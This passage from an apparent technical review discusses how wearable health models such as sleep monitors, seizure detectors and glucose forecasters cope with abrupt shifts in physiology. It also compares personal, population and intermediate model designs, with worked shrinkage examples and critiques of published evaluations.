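If the sensor works, the operator can test saved models on data from after the jump. Resetting to the original model would not help here, because its threshold of 65 misses 98% of sleep. A model saved during an earlier fever, with a threshold near 85, could work immediately. If the jump followed a software update, the operator can also restore the previous software. Oloko-Oba and colleagues recommend planning for this by recording version numbers, checking each update before activating it, and releasing updates in stages.

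If no saved model works, the operator can temporarily use a population model, provided its training data included people in a similar condition. Otherwise, the device should give no sleep estimate. Oloko-Oba and colleagues describe a medical system that passes its most uncertain cases to a human, with the cutoff set so that the model still handles a chosen share of cases, such as 80%.

However, the model's confidence is unreliable after a jump. Here, the old model is 99.97% confident that a reading of 75 means waking, but after the infection the same reading means sleep with 99.97% probability. Once the alarm for unusual inputs goes off, every result should therefore be withheld until the operator has new labels, however confident the model is.

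A few labels can be enough for a simple model. Suppose the wearer's report provides five independent sleeping readings and five waking ones from after the jump. The midpoint between the two averages has a standard error of 1.6 beats, and the refitted model would miss about 2.8% of sleep on average, compared with 2.3% at the ideal threshold. The readings must come from well-separated times, since ten consecutive minutes contain little more information than one.

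The labels also need to be accurate, and people's own reports have gaps. *Monitoring Antiseizure Medication Change Using Ultra Long‐Term Electroencephalogram* (Viana, McWilliam and colleagues, 2026) reports on 65 people with epilepsy who had electrodes under the scalp and kept seizure diaries. The EEG recordings contained 9,190 seizures, while the diaries listed 4,850 events. Diary entries clustered in waking hours, but the recorded seizures occurred throughout the day and night. A detector refitted on diary labels alone would learn to treat many night-time seizures as normal activity. In a brain–computer interface, a short task with known targets avoids this problem.

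Finally, the operator refits the model on data from after the jump and compares it with the frozen copy on labels held back from training. Automatic updates should resume only if the new model is better. The operator should also keep the frozen copy, because recovery from the infection may cause another sudden change. If heart rate drops by 20 beats per minute overnight, the new model's threshold of 85 will label 98% of waking readings as sleep. Switching back to the frozen copy would correct this without retraining.

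### Restarting the sleep monitor without labels

She and her colleagues suggested two ways to recover when nobody can supply labels. In 2019, they proposed setting aside any period in which the monitor detected no sleep or no waking. The operator would analyse those periods separately with the hidden Markov model that produced the first labels. In 2020, they proposed restarting the whole procedure from time to time if the shift in the signal persists.

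Both remedies could work in the heart-rate example because the hidden Markov model doesn't use the old threshold. With enough data from after the jump, it could find one group of readings around 75 and another around 95. The operator would then label the lower group as sleep. The 2020 version already reprocesses all the available data at the end of each day, after the wristband uploads them, so a restart could fit that schedule.

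The main difficulty is choosing the period to analyse. If the operator analyses only the night on which the monitor found no sleep, the data contain no waking readings. A two-state model would still divide the night into two groups, perhaps calm and restless sleep, and label one of them as waking. The new period should therefore include at least one full day and night. The original fit used 36 hours of data, so a restart of the same length would leave the wearer without reliable results for that time.

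The 2019 remedy also has the weakness described above, because a smaller jump may leave enough detected sleep that the remedy isn't triggered. She and her colleagues tested neither remedy.

### AURA's recovery with true labels

*Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (Gerson, Routtenberg and colleagues, September 2026) measured recovery from abrupt changes when true labels were available. It introduced AURA, which updates a large neural network by tracking a much smaller set of numbers, z. A second learned function calculates the network's adjustable parameters from z. Before deployment, AURA learns from labelled sequences how z usually changes.

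For each new labelled example, AURA first predicts z from its previous value. It then compares the network's output with the true label and corrects z by

correction = K × (true label − predicted probabilities)

K, the Kalman gain, controls how far one example can move the estimate of z. It is large when that estimate is uncertain and small when the expected label noise is high. Each example requires only one correction, so AURA can adapt quickly.

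The researchers trained AURA on images whose distortions changed gradually, then tested it on five abrupt changes: pixelation, altered contrast, zoom blur, fog and JPEG compression. Each new distortion lasted 40 updates, with 15 true labels per update. They tested both a linear and a nonlinear version of the function that calculates the network's parameters. The table gives the average classification error.

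| Updates since the change | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.0% | 42.4% |
| 10 | 27.7% | 23.3% |
| 20 | 21.7% | 19.1% |
| 40 | 19.4% | 17.7% |

Error fell by about 58% in both versions, and most of the improvement came in the first ten updates. A method trained on gradual changes can therefore recover from an abrupt one if it receives enough correct labels. But the test used images, and each recovery used 600 labels. For the sleep monitor, 600 labelled ten-minute periods would be 100 hours of data. The researchers reported no results for other methods in this test, so we can't tell whether AURA recovers faster than a model reset to its original parameters.

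Sparse labels would probably slow recovery. In a separate test, Gerson and colleagues used AURA to adapt a wireless receiver to a changing radio channel. With six labels in every time frame, 0.07% of the received bits were wrong, compared with 4.54% with six labels in every fifth frame. AURA still had a lower error than the two other methods tested, but it relied heavily on frequent labels.

Gerson and colleagues acknowledge that after an abrupt change, the previous value of z may be misleading. They suggest adding a change detector, resetting z, or increasing the method's uncertainty about it. A one-number version shows how this last remedy works. If P is the variance of the current estimate and R is the variance of the noise in a new reading, the gain is

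K = P / (P + R)

With P = 1 and R = 9, the gain is 0.1, so an unexpected rise of 20 beats moves the estimate by only 2. If the operator raises P to 9 in response to an alarm, the gain becomes 0.5 and the estimate moves by 10. The estimate also becomes more sensitive to noise, so a false alarm would make it less accurate for a while.

### When the sudden change is the event to detect

So far, the aim has been to keep the model accurate despite the change, but a health monitor may exist to detect that change. If the operator adapts the model until an infection looks normal, the monitor can classify sleep correctly but still fail to report the infection.

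Suppose a monitor compares each night's average sleeping heart rate with a personal baseline, and after each night moves the baseline 20% of the way towards the new value. An infection raises sleeping heart rate by 20 beats per minute and keeps it there. The monitor reports a rise of 20 on the first night, 16 on the second, 10 on the fourth and 4 on the eighth, although the wearer is no better. If it sends an alert only after five consecutive nights with a rise of more than 10, it will never send one.

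Quality checks can hide an event in the same way. Many wearables screen for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Oloko-Oba and colleagues warn that simple filters can mistake it, or a rapid change in heart rate, for corrupted data. When a reading suggests high risk but its quality is low, they recommend taking another measurement or using a different sensor before sending an alert. This is safer than discarding the reading or trusting it.

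The sleep monitor separates the two tasks by adapting its rule for deciding when the wearer is asleep, but calculating the features for predicting infection from the original heart-rate readings. Subtracting each night's average from those readings would erase any rise in the average. It would not change the variation of heart rate during sleep, which was the best predictor in the 2020 version. Dividing by each night's standard deviation as well would make that variation equal to 1 every night, so it could no longer help predict infection.

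Changes in epilepsy medication require the same separation. If a person's seizures rise from their usual 10 a week to 15 after a doctor reduces the dose, an operator who adjusts the detector to keep alarms at 10 would hide the harm. Viana and colleagues compared counts of expert-reviewed seizures before and after 160 medication changes, and no centre relied on the automatic detector alone.

After dose reductions, Viana and colleagues measured how long each count took to reach its total for the week before the change. The median was 7 days for the EEG count and 13 days for the diary count, so the EEG gave earlier information about the effect of the change. However, the size of the measured effect did not differ significantly between the two methods. Most dose changes were small, with a median of about 6% of a person's total medication.

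Seizure frequency also rises and falls in natural cycles, so a difference between two weeks can reflect a cycle rather than an effect of the medicine. *Early detection of antiseizure medication inefficacy using an implantable continuous EEG system* (Reynolds, Lai and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing new seizure counts with a statistical model of the same person's past trends. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from a single case study. The method also requires the operator to keep the reference model unchanged while assessing the medicine. If the model learned from seizures after the dose change, it would gradually treat the new frequency as normal for that person.

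A fixed reference also goes out of date, for example as a person ages or recovers from surgery. The operator should update it, but only with data from periods that a clinician or other independent evidence has confirmed as normal for that person. If a new medicine becomes permanent, the operator can start a second reference once the person's condition has settled. The operator can then measure later changes against the new reference, and compare it with the old one to see what the medicine changed.

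## Choosing between a personal model and a population model

After an infection or a change of medicine, a model fitted to one person can be less accurate than a population model fitted without that person's data. The choice between them therefore depends on how long people stay the same, as well as how much they differ from one another and how much data each supplies.

### What a personal model gains and what it costs

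A population model has to use one rule for everyone. Suppose one person's heart rate averages 50 in sleep and 70 in waking, another's averages 62 and 82, and the standard deviation is 10 in every case. The best thresholds for separating sleep from waking are then 60 for the first person and 72 for the second. If sleep and waking are equally common, these personal thresholds misclassify 16% of minutes, while a shared threshold of 66 misclassifies 20%.

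The gain from personalisation can be larger when people also use the labels differently. Washington (2025) points out in *Personalization of AI Using Personal Foundation Models* that one person's "moderately stressed" may be another's "lightly stressed".

The main drawback of a personal model is a shortage of data, especially on rare events. Someone who catches three colds a year has a 78% chance of catching none in a given month, so a model trained on one month of that person's data would probably have no example of a cold to learn from. A population model trained on a thousand such months from different people would have about 250.

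A personal model also depends on the person staying the same. Canali, Falcetta and colleagues (2025), in *Big Data, Machine Learning, and Personalization in Health Systems*, discuss glucose monitors that learn what is normal for one user. As the user ages or changes their habits, the learned baseline may become wrong. They add that users have to collect and label the training data, and that a personal model may need to be simpler to keep the computation manageable.

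### Mixing personal and population data

Shrinkage is a way of combining the two kinds of data. Suppose an operator wants to estimate one person's average sleeping heart rate, θ. Across people, these averages have a mean of μ and a variance of τ². Readings from one person vary around θ with a variance of σ², and the operator has n independent readings with an average of x̄. The combined estimate is

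estimate = w x̄ + (1 − w) μ

where w is the weight on the personal data. The expected squared error is σ²/n for the personal average and, across people, τ² for the population mean. The two errors are independent, so the expected squared error of the mixture is

w² σ²/n + (1 − w)² τ²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n) = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

If the between-person variance τ² is 16 and the within-person variance σ² is 100, the ratio σ²/τ² is 6.25. Personal data then has a weight of 5/(5 + 6.25), or 0.44, after five readings and 0.8 after 25.

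| Readings from the person | Weight on personal data | Squared error, personal average | Squared error, population mean | Squared error, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 100 | 16 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 20 | 16 | 8.9 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 4 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 1 | 16 | 0.9 |

The personal average is more accurate than the population mean from the seventh reading onward, but the mixture of the two is better than either at every sample size.

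The mixture is best on average across people, but not for everyone. With 25 readings, it is less accurate than the personal average for anyone whose true average is more than 6 beats from the population mean. If people's averages are normally distributed, about 13% of people are that far from the mean.

### When the person's average moves

Now suppose the person's true average moves from 4 beats above the population mean to 6 below it. The old personal average is wrong by 10 beats, plus its original sampling error, so its expected squared error is 10² + 4 = 104. The population mean's expected squared error is 6² = 36.

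| Estimate | Squared error before the move | Squared error after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Population mean | 16 | 36 |
| Average of 25 old readings | 4 | 104 |
| Mixture with a weight of 0.8 on the old readings | 3.2 | 87.2 |
| Average of 25 old and 5 new readings | – | 72.8 |
| Mixture with a weight of 0.44 on the 5 new readings | – | 15.1 |

Shrinkage towards the population mean gives little protection here, because the formula still weights the 25 old readings as if they described the present. Combining five new readings with the population mean works much better.

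If the operator expects people to change, the formula can allow for it. Let ρ be the correlation, across people, between a person's true average when the data were collected and the same person's average now. If the spread between people stays the same, the best weight is

w = ρ τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

With ρ = 0.5, the 25 old readings get a weight of 0.4. More old readings could never raise that weight above 0.5, so a long history is less useful for someone who changes a lot.

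### The BiheartS study of sleep quality

Abdalazim, Alchieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Domain Shift on Predicting Perceived Sleep Quality from Wearables*, compared population and personalised models on two datasets. They collected the first, BiheartS, from ten students aged 20 to 25, nine of them men. For 30 nights, each student wore a smart ring and two wristbands, one on each wrist, and rated the night's sleep the next morning. The second, M2sleep, came from 16 people who wore the same type of wristband for 30 nights. The models predicted whether a person would rate a night's sleep as good or bad.

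The two groups were similar in age and lived in the same region, but their data differed. A classifier identified which dataset a night came from with 90.7% balanced accuracy. In statistical tests, 61% of the features had different distributions, or 28% after correcting for the number of tests.

Abdalazim and colleagues compared a population model, trained once on other people's data and then fixed, with a personalised model that started from the same data but learned online. The personalised model predicted each night's rating, then received the true rating and updated. They tested both models on each person, using initial training data from either the other people in the same dataset or the other dataset. They used a simple linear classifier and a small neural network, and averaged the results over 50 random seeds.

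| Tested on | Model and inputs | Population, same dataset | Population, other dataset | Personalised, same dataset | Personalised, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiheartS | Linear, sensors | 64.4% | 49.6% | 69.9% | 62.8% |
| BiheartS | Network, sensors | 63.7% | 45.2% | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| M2sleep | Linear, sensors | 51.3% | 53.1% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| M2sleep | Network, sensors | 55.5% | 57.4% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
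| M2sleep | Network, self-reports | 60.7% | 44.0% | 60.4% | 60.0% |

The population network on BiheartS lost the most from domain shift, the mismatch between training data and data in use. Its score fell by 18.54 percentage points, from 63.73% to 45.19%, below the 52.8% from random guessing. But the same network had beaten the personalised one when the training data came from the same dataset. On M2sleep, the population models that used sensors did slightly better when trained on the other dataset. The personalised models lost less overall, though the linear one lost 7.1 points on BiheartS.

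The study attributes these losses to covariate shift. However, the correlations between features and sleep ratings also differed between the datasets, so the relationship between inputs and labels may have changed too.

The personalised models may also have learned little more than each person's usual answer. If someone rates 70% of nights as good, always predicting "good" is right 70% of the time. The study's personalised baseline guessed at random in proportion to the person's labels so far. For this person, it would be right only 58% of the time, even with the exact proportions. A model could therefore beat the baseline without learning anything from the wristband data. The size of the gain is also uncertain because BiheartS includes only ten people, and the method requires a rating from the user every morning.

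### Other comparisons on heart rate, behaviour and glucose

A model trained only on a person's own data can perform worse than one trained only on other people's data. In *Generalize Then Personalize*, Raju, Ma and colleagues (2026) forecast the heart rates of eight US Army medics as they marched 6.4 kilometres with a 15.9-kilogram pack. They trained each of three types of neural network in three ways, using the other medics' data, the target medic's data alone, or the others' data first and then the target's. They tested every version on the last fifth of the target medic's data.

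Heart rate forecasts covering the next 60 seconds had an average error of 5.9 to 6.2 beats per minute with population models and 8.0 to 8.9 with models trained only on one person's data. Fine-tuning a population model on one person's data gave an error of 5.6 to 5.7. Repeating the last observed heart rate also gave 5.6.

Across both forecast lengths, fine-tuning lowered the average error by only 0.03 to 0.51 beats compared with population training, and none of these differences was statistically significant. With eight people and six comparisons, a difference could be significant only if all eight people changed in the same direction, so the test could easily have missed a real gain. For one medic, all three networks explained less of the variation in heart rate with fine-tuning than with population training, and repeating the last value did better than either method.

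The amount of personal data partly explains when fine-tuning helps. In *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Behavioural Forecasting*, Nicolaou, Malialis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that predict daily steps, screen time and sleep. With about 84 days of data per person, fine-tuning their best population model cut its error in predicting sleep eight days ahead from 34 to 22 minutes. In another dataset, with about 22 hourly observations per person, fine-tuning improved only the forecasts one hour ahead and worsened longer ones by up to 40%.

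Even with 84 days of data, fine-tuning raised one network's error in predicting the next night's sleep by 31%. The reported gains from fine-tuning may also be overstated, because the paper describes fine-tuning on each test user's data but does not mention holding back a later period for testing.

Glucose forecasting accuracy also depends on how much personal data is available. In *PMB-NN* (2026), the median person's average error for forecasts 30 minutes ahead was 27.2 mg/dL after one day of personal calibration, 18.3 after 15 days and 16.2 with the full protocol. Zghal, Cremona and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based blood glucose prediction in pediatric type 1 diabetes patients*, had at most ten days of data from each of 84 children and found that training on one child alone worked poorly. Training on 380 adults, then on the other children, and finally on the target child gave the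 best results, with a mean error of 19.6 mg/dL at 30 minutes on the last fifth of each child's data.

### How tests overrate personal models

Random splits overstate accuracy on personal data and also distort comparisons with population models. Suppose a person records ten one-hour sessions, five while stressed and five while calm. The sensor readings contain no information about stress, but the wristband sits slightly differently each time, so each session has a distinct skin temperature reading.

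If the developer splits the minutes at random into training and test sets, the model can match each test minute to its session and predict that session's label. Its accuracy would be 100% on this test but 50% on new sessions. A population model tested on new people can't do this, so the personal model would appear to have an advantage that it wouldn't have in use.

Published gaps in accuracy between personal and general models can be very large. *Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing* (2025) reports 95.6% accuracy for its best personal model and 69.9% for its best general one. A gap like this is hard to interpret without knowing whether the personal model's test data came from different sessions than its training data.

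Choosing a model's settings on the test period also makes the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a personal model on the same 20 test nights, and each version has a true accuracy of 70%. If their errors are independent, the best version will appear about 85% accurate. For a population model tested on 2,000 nights from 100 people, choosing the best of ten versions in the same way would inflate the apparent accuracy by less than two percentage points. Washington notes that researchers often discuss overfitting to some patients at the expense of others, but seldom examine overfitting to one period of a single person's life.

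Averages can also hide people whom personalisation harms. If seven people gain 10 points of accuracy and three lose 8, the average gain is 4.6 points. *Deep learning for blood glucose prediction* (Lu, Wagle and colleagues, 2026) retested eight published methods on 128 people with type 1 diabetes. On one dataset, errors ranged from 9.9 to 38.5 mg/dL across individuals. Errors were generally higher for people whose glucose was less well controlled, who may need the forecasts most.

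### What to report instead

A fair comparison tests the personal and population models on the same later period, after the developer has fixed all settings on earlier data. It should report:

- each person's result with both models, the number of people whom personalisation made worse, and the size of their losses
- the amount of personal data and the number of labels that each person had to supply
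- accuracy at increasing times after personal training, with and without further updates
- the accuracy of simple personal rules, such as repeating the last value or always giving the person's most common answer
- the exact error measure.

Averaging the error over a forecast period, instead of measuring it only at the end, can change a result considerably. Lu and colleagues found that one method's error was 20.3 mg/dL for forecasts exactly 30 minutes ahead, but 14.2 mg/dL when they averaged over all forecasts up to that point, including the shorter, easier ones.

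Raju and colleagues meet several of these requirements. They used the same final segment for all models, included a simple baseline and published a table of results for each medic. But three of the medics completed only one march, so their test data came from the end of the same march as their training data. Zghal and colleagues tested each child on about two days. Neither study shows how long the benefit of personal training lasts.

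### Designs between the two

The simplest intermediate design adds a personal offset to a population model's prediction:

prediction = f(x) + w r̄

Here f(x) is the population model's output, r̄ is the average of its errors on the person's labelled data (true value minus prediction), and w is the shrinkage weight. With the variances from the earlier example, if the model's heart-rate estimates are an average of 9 beats per minute too low on five readings, the operator adds 4 to every prediction. An offset cannot correct a difference in response, such as a heart rate that rises by 30 beats per minute on the stairs when the model predicts a rise of 10.

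If a good model of the body already exists, fitting a few parameters to each person may be enough. *Sensitivity-driven Personalization of a Glucoregulatory Model for Digital Twin Therapeutics* (2026) fitted six parameters of a glucose model to each person. The error of forecasts 30 minutes ahead fell from 45.9 with population parameters to 19.5 with personal ones.

Abdalazim and colleagues also tried a design that needs no ratings from the new user. It groups similar nights from the training data, trains a population model for each group, and uses the model whose group best matches the new night, so one person's nights can use different models. With self-reported inputs, this raised the network's accuracy on M2sleep from 44.0% to 57.4%, close to the personalised model's 60.0%. On BiheartS, accuracy reached 58.6%, above the personalised model's 51.3%. But users had to answer questions about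 each night to provide these inputs. With sensor data alone, the network reached only 49.4% on BiheartS.

With more labels, an operator can fine-tune a network's last layer or all its layers. Fine-tuning only the last layer assumes that the features learned from other people still suit the new person.

| Design | What the operator fits to the person | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | Nothing | The person supplies no labels, and the training data include many similar people |
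| Models for groups of similar nights | Nothing, but each night selects a model | Labels are unavailable, and a person's nights vary in recognisable ways |
| Personal offset | One number | The person has a few labels and differs mainly in average level |
| A few personal parameters | Selected parts of a trusted model | The main differences between people are already understood |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | A small part of a network | The network's features work for the person, but its decision rule doesn't |
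| Fine-tuning the whole network | Every parameter | The features fail too, and the person can repeat a labelled calibration |
| Training on one person alone | Every parameter, from scratch | The person has a long, stable record, and other people's data are misleading |

In all these designs, the operator should keep the population model as a fallback and continue to score it on the person's recent labels.

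### Training on the wearable device

A personal model can be trained on the user's device, so the user's labelled data need not go to a remote server. The main technical obstacle is memory, because training must store intermediate results that prediction can discard.

*BioTrain* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026) trained whole networks on a low-power chip with 1.5 megabytes of main on-chip memory. Training its EEG network in the usual way, on eight examples at once, would need 5.4 megabytes, so BioTrain processes one example at a time, adds up the calculated changes, and updates the network after the eighth.

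Ordinary batch normalisation doesn't allow this, because it uses averages across all eight examples. BioTrain replaces it with group normalisation, which uses averages within a single example. This reduced peak memory to 0.67 megabytes.

The researchers tested the method on two small datasets. In the EEG dataset, five people either moved their tongue or rested, in four sessions each. In the other, five people made 11 kinds of eye movement in two sessions. Each network trained first on data from four people, then on the first 80% of the fifth person's labelled session, and was tested on the rest. In later sessions, training continued from the network's previous version.

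| Training on the new person | EEG, first session | EEG, later sessions | Eye movements, first session | Eye movements, later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 49.8% | 78.1% | 84.1% |
| Last layer only | 74.8% | 76.2% | 83.3% | 86.5% |
| Whole network, batch normalisation | 80.0% | 78.7% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| Whole network, BioTrain version | 86.4% | 83.9% | 87.7% | 87.2% |

Without personal training, the EEG network was no better than chance. For one person, changing only the last layer raised accuracy to just 56%, which suggests that the features didn't suit that person. The differences between the two whole-network methods are less certain, because accuracy varied widely among the five people.

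A training run of 40 passes through 200 EEG examples would take about eight minutes and draw less than 50 milliwatts. A 320 mAh battery could power about 211 such runs, or 951 for the smaller eye-movement task. The supply of labels is therefore likely to limit updates more than battery power, because each update in these tests needed a new session of known movements. The EEG model performed poorly without personal training, but it had learned from only four people, so this result is weak evidence about population models in general.

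### Whether larger pretrained models make personalisation unnecessary

A model pretrained on enough people might already have learned from someone like the new user. In *Towards User-Generalizable Wearable-Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Guo and Nakayama (2025) argue against personal training because it requires data from every new user and adds a second training stage. Their network learns similar internal features for the same activity, whoever performs it. On three datasets, it performed comparably to existing methods on new users.

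Nicolaou and colleagues provide stronger evidence for large models. They tested TimesFM, a general forecasting model pretrained on more than 100 billion data points, without further training. Its error in predicting the next night's sleep was 10 minutes, compared with 11 to 17 for the fine-tuned models, but its error eight days ahead was 42 minutes, compared with 21 to 28 for the fine-tuned models. On hourly activity data, it did worse than repeating the last value.

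TimesFM also used personal data in this test, because it received 64 days of each person's history as input, while the fine-tuned models received eight days. A large model can therefore adapt to a person through its inputs, without changing its parameters. *GlucoAgent* (2026) similarly uses personal context to forecast glucose 30 to 120 minutes ahead. Adapting through inputs avoids overfitting the parameters to one person, but the history can still be out of date after an abrupt change.

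Washington proposes using pretraining for personalisation instead. A personal foundation model would first learn from one person's unlabelled recordings, for example by predicting hidden parts of a signal, and then from a few labels. Washington cites a stress dataset on which this pretraining clearly helped. On data from nurses working during the COVID-19 outbreak, it did not improve on the baseline models on average, probably because the recordings and labels were irregular. Washington also warns that studies should test pretraining and personalisation separately, because pretraining often helps without personal data.

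The case for using a population model instead of training a personal one is strongest when labels mean the same thing for everyone and the person's history is available as input. A glucose reading or a step count has a common definition, so a model can learn from other people's data how past values relate to future ones. A large population model can still be inaccurate. For example, the EEG foundation models in NeuroAdapt-Bench reached a balanced accuracy of at most 40% on sleep recordings from the ear.

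Two people with identical signals can rate their own stress or sleep quality differently. No amount of data from other people can show which rating a new user would give, so the model needs some of that user's own ratings, either as training data or as input.
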